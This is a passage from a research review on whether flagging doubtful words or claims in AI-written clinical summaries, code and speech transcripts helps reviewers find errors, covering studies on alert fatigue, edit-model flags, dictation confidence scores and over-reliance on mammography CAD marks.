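Hospitals would find it harder to notice clinicians ignoring flags than overriding alerts, because the software records an override but not a highlight that a clinician passes over. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. Applying this measure to flags would require software that records whether the clinician opened the source passage or edited the sentence, and someone to judge whether a sample of these decisions was appropriate.

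### Limits, severity ranking and personal settings

The simplest way to prevent too many flags is to cap them, for example at three per summary, but a cap also limits how many errors the flags can catch. The discharge summaries in Bedi and colleagues' benchmark averaged 8.1 flags and about three unsupported sentences. Under a cap of three, a summary with four unsupported sentences would always have at least one unflagged. Applying the cap after setting the threshold would lose the guarantee on missed errors. Including the cap in the calibration would restore the guarantee, but for long documents there may be no threshold that keeps missed errors within the limit.

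How the system chooses which flags to keep under the cap also matters. In Bedi and colleagues' example visit note, a system that kept only the three lowest-scoring flags would mark the follow-up appointment and two general sentences about monitoring, and would drop the flag on the new carvedilol prescription. The carvedilol sentence was supported, but most clinicians would rather check a dose than a follow-up appointment.

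A system could instead rank flags by the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, though it is difficult to choose how much weight to give each harm. If a wrong dose counts as ten times as harmful as a wrong appointment, a dose with a 15% chance of being wrong (0.15 × 10 = 1.5) ranks above an appointment with a 60% chance (0.6 × 1 = 0.6).

Combining severity ranking with a cap can also make a stricter setting miss more errors, because raising the threshold can bring in a high-severity flag that pushes out a flag on a real error. Conformal risk control does not allow for this, so the developer would need a method such as Learn Then Test, which Bedi and colleagues used for omissions.

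A system could show low-priority flags less prominently instead of dropping them, as some hospitals do with tiered alerts. Pale highlights in the text might work, but flags hidden behind a button would resemble the on-request warnings that physicians in the 2008 trial almost never opened.

Letting each clinician choose how many flags to see has some appeal, though not everyone will use the setting. In the 2008 trial, half of the physicians who received automatic alerts changed their threshold, as did three of the 14 in the on-request group. Software could also learn to hide flags similar to those a clinician dismisses, but dismissals are a poor guide to what is safe to hide. Reviewers judged only 12% of the outpatient clinicians' overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, so software trained on those overrides would have learned to hide needed warnings.

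The Dutch trial is the best test of selecting alerts by severity, but it concerned drug alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts, required justifications for overriding serious alerts, and software that learns from each prescriber have worked only in single-site studies. Bedi and colleagues' small clinician study compared flags with no flags, so it did not test caps, severity ranking or personal settings. A hospital could test a cap of three flags by randomizing clinicians to the cap or no cap and counting the seeded errors each group corrects.

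## Do highlights help people find errors in AI-written text?

Highlights can help, but in the experiments so far, the clear gains came when most flags marked real errors and people could check them quickly. Flagging words that the model had given a low probability did not help programmers correct code. In an experiment with medical questions, the same kind of flag made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. None of these experiments used clinical summaries or tested clinicians, so they are evidence about how people treat flagged text in general.

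### How much can well-placed flags help?

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of flag on the same code. They gave 30 programmers from a large American technology company three short programming problems each. Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model, had already produced a solution to each problem, and every solution contained errors. The programmers had up to ten minutes per problem to make the code work. Each programmer saw one solution with no flags, one with flags on low-probability tokens, and one with flags on tokens that other programmers had tended to change. The researchers randomized the order of the problems and which flags went with which problem.

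The flags on tokens that programmers tended to change came from what the researchers call an edit model, which was a tally of earlier corrections. Before the experiment, six other programmers corrected each solution, and the system flagged every token that at least four of them had changed or removed, a total of 203 characters across the three solutions. For the low-probability flags, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.694, which flagged 205 characters. The two kinds of flags therefore covered almost the same amount of text and differed only in where they fell.

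One problem was to write code that converts a number to base 7. Codex's solution was nearly right but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit model flagged only that "0". The low-probability flags marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", all of which were correct.

| | No flags | Low-probability flags | Edit-model flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per problem (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
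| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Ran into the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Characters added to the code | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of the flags, rated 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Programmers who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner with edit-model flags than with low-probability flags, a statistically significant difference. They finished 40 seconds sooner with edit-model flags than with no flags, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). On all three problems, accuracy was highest with edit-model flags and lowest with low-probability flags, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

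The ten-minute limit makes these results harder to interpret. On two of the problems, everyone who finished in time passed all the tests, so the accuracy figures there mostly reflect who finished. The limit probably also shrank the differences in completion time, because most programmers in two of the three conditions reached it.

This edit model can't be built for a new document until six people have corrected that document, so the experiment is better read as a test of what good flags could do. The flags made programmers modestly faster and may have made them more accurate, but 30 participants were too few to confirm the gain in accuracy. They still rated the flags' usefulness as only about neutral.

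A general edit model would have to learn from records of past edits. Such records exist for clinical notes, since Zhou and colleagues compared tens of thousands of AI scribe drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that if people never notice a certain kind of error, they never edit it, and the model does not learn to flag it. People also edit for style, so some flags would fall on wording that the clinician merely dislikes.

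Token probabilities worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 120 people, recruited online, to pick the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. Everyone used an AI search tool built on GPT-3 to find the measurements. One group saw plain text. A second group saw red highlights on measurements to which the model gave a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw those plus green highlights on all the others.

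Each person made three choices. On the first two, the tool mostly gave correct measurements, and all three groups did well. On the third, its first answer often contained a wrong cargo space figure that had a low probability, so the highlighted versions showed that number in red. Among people who saw plain text, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green.

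The researchers made the flags this accurate by putting the true measurements into the model's hidden instructions for every question except the first one of the third choice. As a result, the model was usually confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. In the third group, a confidently wrong number would have been highlighted in green, and the experiment did not test how people would respond to that.

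The highlights also covered only measurements, and for most of them the score came from a single token, the whole number before the decimal point. This avoids the problem of the harmless verb in the furosemide example, because two different cargo volumes are never two wordings of the same fact. The low-probability flags on code weren't restricted this way, and many of them marked places where the model had several equally good options.

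### Fewer edits to unflagged code: neglect or good targeting?

Programmers left 87.1% of the unflagged tokens as Codex had written them when they saw edit-model flags, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when they saw no flags. This could mean the flags made programmers neglect the rest of the code, which is the main worry about flags in clinical summaries.

However, the two percentages cover different tokens. The 79.3% includes the tokens that the edit model would have flagged, and these needed changing more often than the rest. A fair comparison has to follow the same tokens with and without flags. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this for the flagged tokens, and their averages are enough to estimate the figures for the unflagged ones:

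| Tokens left unchanged | With the flags showing | Same tokens, no flags showing |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the edit model | 35.3% | 53.5% |
| Not flagged by the edit model | 87.1% | about 87% (calculated) |
| Flagged for low probability | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Not flagged for low probability | 80.9% | about 80% (calculated) |

The edit-model flags led programmers to change more of the flagged tokens. Programmers edited the unflagged tokens about as often with the flags as without them, which suggests that the gap between 87.1% and 79.3% reflects good targeting. The comparison is rough because the mix of problems differed somewhat between conditions.

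The same table suggests why the low-probability flags failed. With no flags showing, programmers changed 23% of the tokens that the low-probability rule would have flagged and 21% of all tokens, so the rule was barely better than chance at finding code that needed changing. Showing its flags also hardly altered what programmers did. Programmers changed 47% of the tokens that the edit model picked out when no flags were showing, and 65% when its flags were showing.

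Edit counts don't show whether programmers neglected unflagged errors, though, because a programmer could change just as many unflagged tokens and still miss the one that mattered. In one small example, the base 7 problem, Codex's code had another fault besides the extra "0": it lacked a line for a special case that the tests did not cover. No flag could mark the missing line, just as no flag in a summary can mark an omission. Three of the nine programmers with edit-model flags submitted code with this fault, compared with three of ten with low-probability flags and two of eleven with none.

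These numbers are too small to show a difference in how many people missed the fault. Among people who missed it, those with edit-model flags submitted their code after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 minutes for those without flags. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the people with flags may have relied on them too much, but call the evidence inconclusive.

More worrying, several programmers said in interviews that they took the absence of flags as a sign that the code was correct. Clinicians could make the same assumption about a summary, and they would be wrong whenever the system missed an error. The researchers warn that people who used to trust the AI's text too much may come to trust the flags too much instead.

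### Words, steps or whole answers

An AI system can show uncertainty for single words, for steps in an argument or for the whole text. Villavicencio and colleagues tested these options on 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from gpt-4o-mini, which got four of them wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the AI's answer or search Google on the same page.

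The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 48. The first group saw only the answer. The second saw a bar showing how unsure the model was about the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage on each, and the fourth saw the red word highlights. The word highlights came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own ratings of its uncertainty.

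| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word highlights produced a statistically significant rise in agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, the gains and losses roughly canceled out, and people's accuracy did not improve.

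Villavicencio and colleagues think that word-level cues reassure people. A possible reason is that models often give high probabilities to the words of a wrong answer. Such an answer would have few highlights, or only pale ones, and a reader who knows that red means doubt could take this as a sign that the answer is correct. The same could happen with such an error in a clinical summary. But the researchers did not measure how well the highlights predicted errors, so this explanation is a guess.

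The diagram of steps, by contrast, reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. The researchers see a risk that people treat the diagram as a replacement for checking. However, most of the drop in searching seems to have come on questions where the AI was right and a search was least needed. With the diagram, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. The experiment detected no clear difference between the two in the group without uncertainty information.

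These better-targeted searches did not raise accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant who reported checking everything carefully on the web got only half of the answers right. Checking a dose against a medication list is much easier, so flags that direct people to the right place may help more in a clinical summary than they did in this study.

The whole-answer bar did not improve accuracy either. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a conversational warning ("I'm not sure, but") raised accuracy by nine percentage points, even though the researchers placed the warnings at random. A plain sentence may be easier to notice or understand than a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues modelled their questions on that experiment, but the AI answers and participants were different, so the results are only loosely comparable.

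The three displays differed in how they calculated and drew the uncertainty, as well as in size. The word highlights might have done better with a better uncertainty score. The experiment is therefore good evidence about these displays, but weaker evidence that words are the wrong unit to highlight.

Interviews help a little in choosing a format. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed their 30 programmers several alternative designs:

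- **A single score for the whole solution.** Most disliked it because it would not help them find the error. One said that a low score would make them throw the code away and start again.
- **Exact percentages.** The programmers almost unanimously rejected these as distracting and hard to interpret.
- **Darker and lighter shades.** Some liked these, because they could begin with the most doubtful parts of a long text. Others did not.
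- **Flags that update during editing.** Most found this disruptive and preferred a button that recalculates the flags.

Several programmers also wanted to set the threshold themselves, and some suggested flagging whole lines or blocks that do one job. They did not want many flags. One recalled seeing low-probability flags on every second or third line and ignoring them all as noise.

The SUV experiment used only one or two colours because pilot tests with more colours had worked less well. Villavicencio and colleagues highlighted words in many shades. Some participants found that the highlights guided attention, and others described them as visual noise.

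In a clinical summary, the closest equivalent to a block that does one job is a claim, such as "furosemide 40 mg daily". A clinician who sees the whole claim flagged knows what to compare with the record, but one who sees "furosemide", "40" and "daily" shaded separately has to work out what the doubt is about. No experiment has compared these two formats on summaries.

### Giving the reader something to do

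Highlighting numbers in red helped in the SUV experiment because it made people ask the tool again, mostly when its answer was wrong. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people whose first question already asked for the full comparison between the two cars. On the second choice, where the tool's answer was right, 2 of 19 people without highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 5 of 24 in the two groups with highlights. On the third choice, where the answer was wrong, 2 of 19 did so without highlights and 15 of 31 with them.

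Even so, about half of the people in the groups with highlights did not check the doubtful answer, although a second question took little effort and would have returned the right number. Going to the source seems to have been safer. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, 93% of people with an ordinary search engine got the hard choice right, compared with 53–58% of people with highlights in this one. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that highlights recover only part of the accuracy people lose when they stop looking things up.

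People also need the highlight to notice errors that look obvious in hindsight. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an earlier version of the paper, that the incorrect cargo space figure was very small for a large car. Few people questioned it from the number alone.

A highlight alone does not explain what is wrong. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study could not tell whether to delete the flagged code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. Others wanted to hover over a flag and see a reason. They had little use for a list of alternative tokens, because typing a small correction was faster than choosing one. Less experienced programmers struggled more to understand what to do with the flags. Across all conditions, those with less than a year of Python passed 8.3% of the tests, compared with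 51.5% for those with more than five years.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that highlights doubtful passages in a long AI answer and lists them beside the text, with the most doubtful first. Clicking on a passage opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source or asking another model. The design came from interviews with 12 people, who wanted to see the most doubtful points first and open the details only when they needed them.

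The researchers then tested U-Lens on 18 people aged 18 to 26, most of them university students. Participants had exactly five checks to review an AI-written text about a person, an event or a scientific topic before passing it to a teammate. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence's support as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same underlying score, but U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text and possible contradictions between them.

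| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judged the checked text correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

U-Lens saved time and almost eliminated wasted checks. The difference in how accurately people judged the text they checked could be due to chance. Participants chose the suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following instructions. Several said the card helped them decide what to ask or search for. Eight of the 18 found parts of the explanations too long or repetitive, and one wanted only the reason for the doubt.

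Some participants also described neglecting unflagged text. One had not read it very carefully, and another said they would never check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. A third instead spent extra effort looking for problems outside the marked passages. The experiment did not count the errors that people left in unflagged text, so it cannot show whether neglect reduced the benefit. It also did not include a version with no uncertainty information, so the gains are measured only against the sentence labels.

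Participants in the U-Lens study also had an easier job than a clinician would in one respect. The researchers chose texts with a moderate number of errors and left out those that were almost flawless, so nearly every check on a marked passage found something. In Bedi and colleagues' visit notes, only about 28% of flags marked an unsupported sentence. That is still over six times the 4.4% expected from random flags, whereas the low-probability flags on code were barely better than random. None of the experiments with human participants tested flags that are far better than chance but still mostly false alarms, which is what a good checker produces on clinical summaries.

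With flags like these, it matters a lot how quickly clinicians can dismiss a false alarm. A label such as "the record has 20 mg, the summary has 40 mg", with a link to the medication list, lets them check the dose in seconds, but only a checker that has read the record can supply it. If the same words just have a red background, clinicians have to search the chart, and those who find nothing wrong seven times out of ten may stop searching.

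## What did highlighting doubtful words do for dictation?

Researchers have been highlighting doubtful words in dictated text for more than twenty years, with little overall benefit. In the most informative experiment, people found more of the errors the software had underlined but seemed to miss more of the others, so the total number they found hardly changed. The evidence is relevant to AI scribes because they too begin by turning speech into text.

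### How a recognizer scores its words

Older speech recognizers consider many possible word sequences for the same sound. Software can group the words that compete for the same moment and give each a probability, so that the probabilities in a group add up to 1. Silence can also be a candidate. The transcript uses the most likely candidate from each group, and its probability serves as the word's confidence score. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen" and the software gives "fifty" a probability of 0.55, "fifteen" 0.43 and silence 0.02. The transcript then shows "fifty", with a confidence of 0.55.

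This arrangement, called a word confusion network, can also point to missing words. If silence has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, the transcript omits "no", but the network still records where it might have been.

Newer recognizers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, are neural networks that turn sound directly into text. Their confidence scores often come from the model's output probabilities, like the token probabilities of a language model. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) explain in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* that these recognizers are more accurate but tend to be overconfident. In the nine commercial and open systems they tested, words that the recognizer left out had no score.

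*Pisets* (2026) describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews. The system also looks for disagreement between two recognizers, and between one recognizer's transcripts of the original recording and a stretched version of it. Comparing two recognizers resembles checking a summary with a second model, and comparing one recognizer's two transcripts resembles sampling the same model repeatedly.

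### Why the errors are hard to see

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) defines the word error rate as the number of words a speech recognizer replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct text.

A typing mistake often produces a non-word that a spellchecker can catch, but a recognizer's mistakes are real words. Dropped words are worse because there is nothing on the page to look wrong. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, give these examples, slightly shortened here:

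| Doctor said | Transcript had | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamune 4 mg | Verapamil 4 mg | A transplant drug becomes a heart drug |
| The patient disagreed | The patient did agree | A refusal becomes consent |
| Allergies: furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine, yellow dye | Allergies: yellow dye | Three allergies disappear |
| Oxycodone every 4 hours as needed | Oxycodone every 4 hours | An optional painkiller becomes a regular one |

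The last error was still in the note after a professional transcriptionist had edited it and the physician had signed it.

The word error rate counts each of these the same as a wrong "the". In *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians instead judged whether the errors in a transcript changed their understanding of the patient's situation. In Zhou and colleagues' data, only 5.7% of the software's errors were clinically significant, so most flags that correctly mark a misheard word would still mark a clinically insignificant error.

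### What happened when software underlined doubtful words

Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, highlighted suspect words and added a command that moved the cursor to the next one. They concluded from simple experiments that these functions could be valuable. In a trial with simulated errors, participants corrected text 13% faster with highlighting, well below the 46% that a mathematical model had predicted. Participants had to correct every error in each sentence, so the trial could not show whether highlighting made them overlook unmarked errors.

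Vertanen and Kristensson tested the effect of highlighting doubtful words in their 2008 paper *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*. Sixteen people at the University of Cambridge dictated 40 short paragraphs of about 20 words each. For half of the paragraphs, the software underlined low-confidence words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence, and showed possible missing words as underlined gaps. Participants then clicked on every error they could find, without the original paragraph on screen. The software had the correct text and fixed each error immediately, so the measured time covered finding errors but not typing corrections.

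Vertanen and Kristensson then separated the errors with a confidence of 0.9 or less, which were visibly underlined, from the rest, whose underlining was too pale to notice.

| | Without underlining | With underlining | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlined errors found | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Other errors found | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |
| All errors found | 81% | 84% | 0.388 |
| Seconds per paragraph | 9.0 | 9.7 | 0.372 |

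With underlining, participants found more of the marked errors but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two changes were about the same size. The drop for unmarked errors could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Without underlining, participants found both kinds of error equally often, so the unmarked errors were not harder to spot.

If the gain and the loss are both 11 percentage points, underlining helps only when it covers more than half of the errors. It seems to have covered about 60% here, if the rates of false and missed marks that Vertanen and Kristensson report are shares of all words. On the same reading, about 40% of the underlined words were errors, compared with 8.5% of words overall. The marks were therefore much better than chance, but most were false alarms, like the flags from a good checker on clinical summaries. Participants coped well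 with the false alarms, and clicked on slightly fewer correct words with underlining than without (4.1 against 5.4 per person).

Bedi and colleagues' checker caught 88% of unsupported sentences in visit notes. If flags with that coverage again raised detection of flagged errors by 11 percentage points and lowered detection of unflagged errors by 11, readers would find about 8 percentage points more errors overall (0.88 × 11 − 0.12 × 11). But the loss on unflagged errors could grow as flags become more reliable, because readers would have more reason to trust unflagged text.

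The gaps for missing words did not seem to help. Participants found 73% of dropped words whether or not the software showed the gaps.

### Newer recognizers, similar results

Kuhn and colleagues first tested how well confidence scores find errors in current speech recognizers. They ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognizers, including those of Amazon and Google. For each transcript they chose the confidence threshold with the best F1, which required the correct text. Even with this advantage, average precision was only 41–55% and average recall 36–64% across recognizers. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for one recognizer and 0.94 for another.

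These figures exclude 7,489 dropped words, which by a rough calculation made up nearly a fifth of all errors. With marks like these, people who checked only the highlighted words would leave about half of the errors or more in the text, although *Pisets* suggests that highlighting lets people correct a transcript quickly without reading all of it. Echo360, whose video platform transcribes recordings, warns users that word confidence is no substitute for reading the entire transcript.

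In the second part of the study, 36 native German speakers each corrected three Whisper transcripts while the recording played only once. About 6% of the words were wrong. Each person worked with no marks, with wavy red underlining on about 4% of the words, and with underlining on 13–21% of the words under a stricter threshold. Kuhn and colleagues warned them that some marked words would be correct and some unmarked words wrong. Participants removed 47% of the errors with no marks, 48% with few marks and 45% with many, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

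With few marks, participants had 2.64 times the odds of editing a marked error compared with an unmarked one (95% confidence interval 1.87 to 3.73). If they corrected 48% of errors overall, that would be very roughly 60% of the marked errors and 40% of the others. With many marks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so people had probably stopped using the marks to decide where to look.

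Kuhn and colleagues do not report how often people corrected the same errors without marks, so the marked errors may have been more obvious anyway. But if the marks drew attention to them, participants must have corrected fewer of the unmarked errors, because the total number corrected did not rise. That would match the pattern Vertanen and Kristensson found.

Participants were lukewarm about the highlighting. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), they rated light highlighting 4.1 and heavy highlighting 3.3. Of the 16 who commented on it, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while. But people editing while a recording plays have no time to check a doubtful word, so highlighting might work better for those who can stop and replay the recording.

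### Slowing down doubtful sentences

Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tried an alternative to highlighting for people who can't look at a screen. Forty-eight people recruited online read short sentences aloud, and a computer voice read back what Google's recognizer had heard. The software slowed the whole sentence if the recognizer's confidence was below 0.93.

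| Playback | Correct about whether there was an error | Seconds to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.52 |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.43 |
| Slow when confidence was low | 85% | 4.85 |
| Beep when confidence was low | 79% | 5.42 |

Selective slowing was significantly better than slowing everything, but its advantage over normal speed could be due to chance (p = 0.1). Nowrin and Vertanen do not separate errors in slowed sentences from those in normal-speed sentences, so we can't tell whether people became less careful when the voice did not slow down.

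Participants often knew that something was wrong but could not tell what it was. Across all four kinds of playback, they located only 49% of the errors and only 2% of the added words, even though the correct sentence was on the screen.

### Errors in dictated clinical notes

None of these three later experiments was designed to test clinicians. The evidence about clinicians comes from the errors that remain in notes after review. Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health systems dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording.

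| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with any error | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 209 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 129 | 41 | 32 |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 92 | 21 | 17 |

Speech recognizers have improved since 2016, so the first row is out of date. The later rows are more useful for judging review. Transcriptionists removed more than 90% of the clinically significant errors, and physicians then removed about half of what was left. Dropped words made up 35% of the software's errors and 41% of those in signed notes, which fits the idea that they are harder to notice than wrong words.

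The transcriptionists also flagged words they could not make out, by typing question marks around a blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Even a conspicuous flag that always marks a real gap doesn't help if the physician signs without reading. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many marks physicians resolved, so the share they ignored is unknown.

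For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) observed or interviewed 17 family physicians near Toronto in autumn 2024. Some used scribes that displayed a live transcript. They liked seeing that the tool was working but found the moving text distracting, and some paused the conversation to correct errors. Red marks on a live transcript would probably add to the distraction, and many of the corrections might be unnecessary because a misheard word does not always affect the final note.

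### When every word is right but the note is wrong

A speech recognizer's confidence score covers only the step from sound to words, but a scribe also has to turn the words into a note. Huang and colleagues describe a scribe that put a woman's leg pain in her husband's note after he mentioned it during his visit. Another patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. The table compares these errors with the drug error above. Its last two columns are predictions based on how the methods work.

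| Error in the note | Would low recognizer confidence flag it? | Would a checker that reads the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| "Verapamil" misheard for "Rapamune" | Sometimes | No, because the transcript has "verapamil" too |
| Wife's leg pain given to the patient | No | Often, if the transcript makes clear whose leg it is |
| Passing heartburn listed as the main diagnosis | No | Sometimes, if it judges importance as well as presence |

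The two scores therefore catch different errors, and a scribe could use both. Neither helps with information that nobody said aloud. One physician's note left out a patient's metastatic cancer because the physician and patient both knew about it and had not mentioned it.

The second step can also hide errors made in the first. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the doctor said "follow up in 3 to 5 days" and the software wrote "neck veins are evaluated". Someone reading the transcript might notice that the sentence is out of place, but a language model writing the note could move it to the physical examination, where it would look normal. A model that corrects transcripts can also insert words the speaker never said, according to *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), which recommends marking the corrected passages.

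One remedy would be to pass the recognizer's confidence score for each word on to the note. If a drug name in the note depends on a low-confidence word, the interface could flag the whole claim, show the alternative ("verapamil" or "Rapamune"?) and play the relevant few seconds of audio. To limit false alarms, it could do this only for words such as drug names, doses and negations. Audio would also help with a problem one physician described to Huang and colleagues, that when a note contained something he did not remember, he could not tell whether he had missed it or the scribe had made it up.

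Memory is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and clinical review. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants had spoken the words seconds earlier and could dismiss most false alarms without looking anything up. In Zhou and colleagues' study, half of the notes were still unsigned 23 hours after the transcript came back. Five of the 17 physicians in Huang and colleagues' study also said they remembered visits less well when a scribe took the notes. Clinicians who can't rely on memory have more to gain from a flag on a real error but are also less likely to notice an unflagged one.

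## Do readers overlook what is not marked? The record of mammography

Radiologists worked with computer marks long before anyone flagged text written by a language model. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) software that analyses a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and marks spots that could be cancer. The radiologist then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

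In several experiments, readers missed more of the cancers that computer-aided detection (CAD) left unmarked when they used CAD than when they read without it. In American practice, CAD brought no clear overall benefit, although a large English trial found that one reader with CAD did as well as two without. These studies measure sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls for more tests, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom the reader does not recall.

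### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the software fails. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found no significant effect of the marks on average, but it included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed. The 2004 study therefore used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, chosen so that the software had missed 20 of the cancers. In 11 of those it had marked only the wrong places, and in nine it had marked nothing.

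Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the marks. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, so the researchers showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers to see whether the images were simply hard. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

| Case | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
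| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were hard to see. After six experienced readers reviewed them, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even with those six excluded, readers with marks recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers working without marks.

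The two groups were different people, and they could not be randomly assigned because the researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first one's results. The readers with marks also did worse on correctly marked cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If the whole 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers comes from that reluctance, the loss from missing marks falls from 25 points to about 16 for cancers with no marks, and from 13 to about 4 for those with marks elsewhere.

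The loss was larger when an image had no marks, and the readers had some reason to trust such images. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers without any mark. The new set had nine, and nobody told the readers. Only ten of them returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those thought that the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought that its marks had been more useful. Clinicians might be just as slow to notice that flags had become less reliable after a vendor replaced the model behind a scribe. A summary with no flags is the closest equivalent to an unmarked mammogram, and clinicians may be most likely to miss an error there.

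A study by Taplin and colleagues avoids the problem of different readers by having the same doctors judge 341 mammograms with and without the software. Patient Care reported that doctors were less likely to recommend further evaluation of a visible lesion when the software didn't mark it than when they worked without the software. Taplin commented that "it is hard to ignore the technology".

Laboratory studies have found the same pattern often enough that psychologists have named it the over-reliance effect. *The message matters*, citing experiments by Drew, Zheng, Kunar and others, reports that correct marks reduce missed cancers, but that misses increase sharply when the software fails to mark a cancer or marks the wrong area.

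### Not looking, or looking and dismissing

Readers can miss an unmarked cancer because they never look at it, or because they see it and decide it is harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates the search stage from the decision stage and suggests that marks affect both. A mark draws attention to one area, leaving less for the others. In one of the paper's experiments, people were also more likely to call a cancer benign when the software had marked the wrong place. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) likewise found that people misidentified masses more often when the masses were outside the marked area.

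A 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues gives some idea of how modern AI affects readers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at those images less often and for less time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that readers coped much better with false alarms, and that their eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong.

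That last finding seems odd at first, because readers can't know in advance which suggestions are wrong. If they had skimmed every image the AI called clear, their gaze would have changed on the healthy ones too. Readers normally look at a cancer for a while, so perhaps a false all-clear cut that look short. This would be closer to dismissing a suspicious spot than to never seeing it, though the reports don't establish this.

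Measured changes in gaze can be very small. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract published in 2026, reports that the average fixation on images with false alarms lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds without AI. Such differences are more useful as clues to how people read images than as measures of harm.

Someone reviewing a summary can miss an error in the same two ways. They may skip an unflagged sentence, or they may read it, feel a slight doubt about a dose and let it pass because the system did not flag it. Making every sentence visible would help only with the skipped sentences.

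### When the AI suggests an answer

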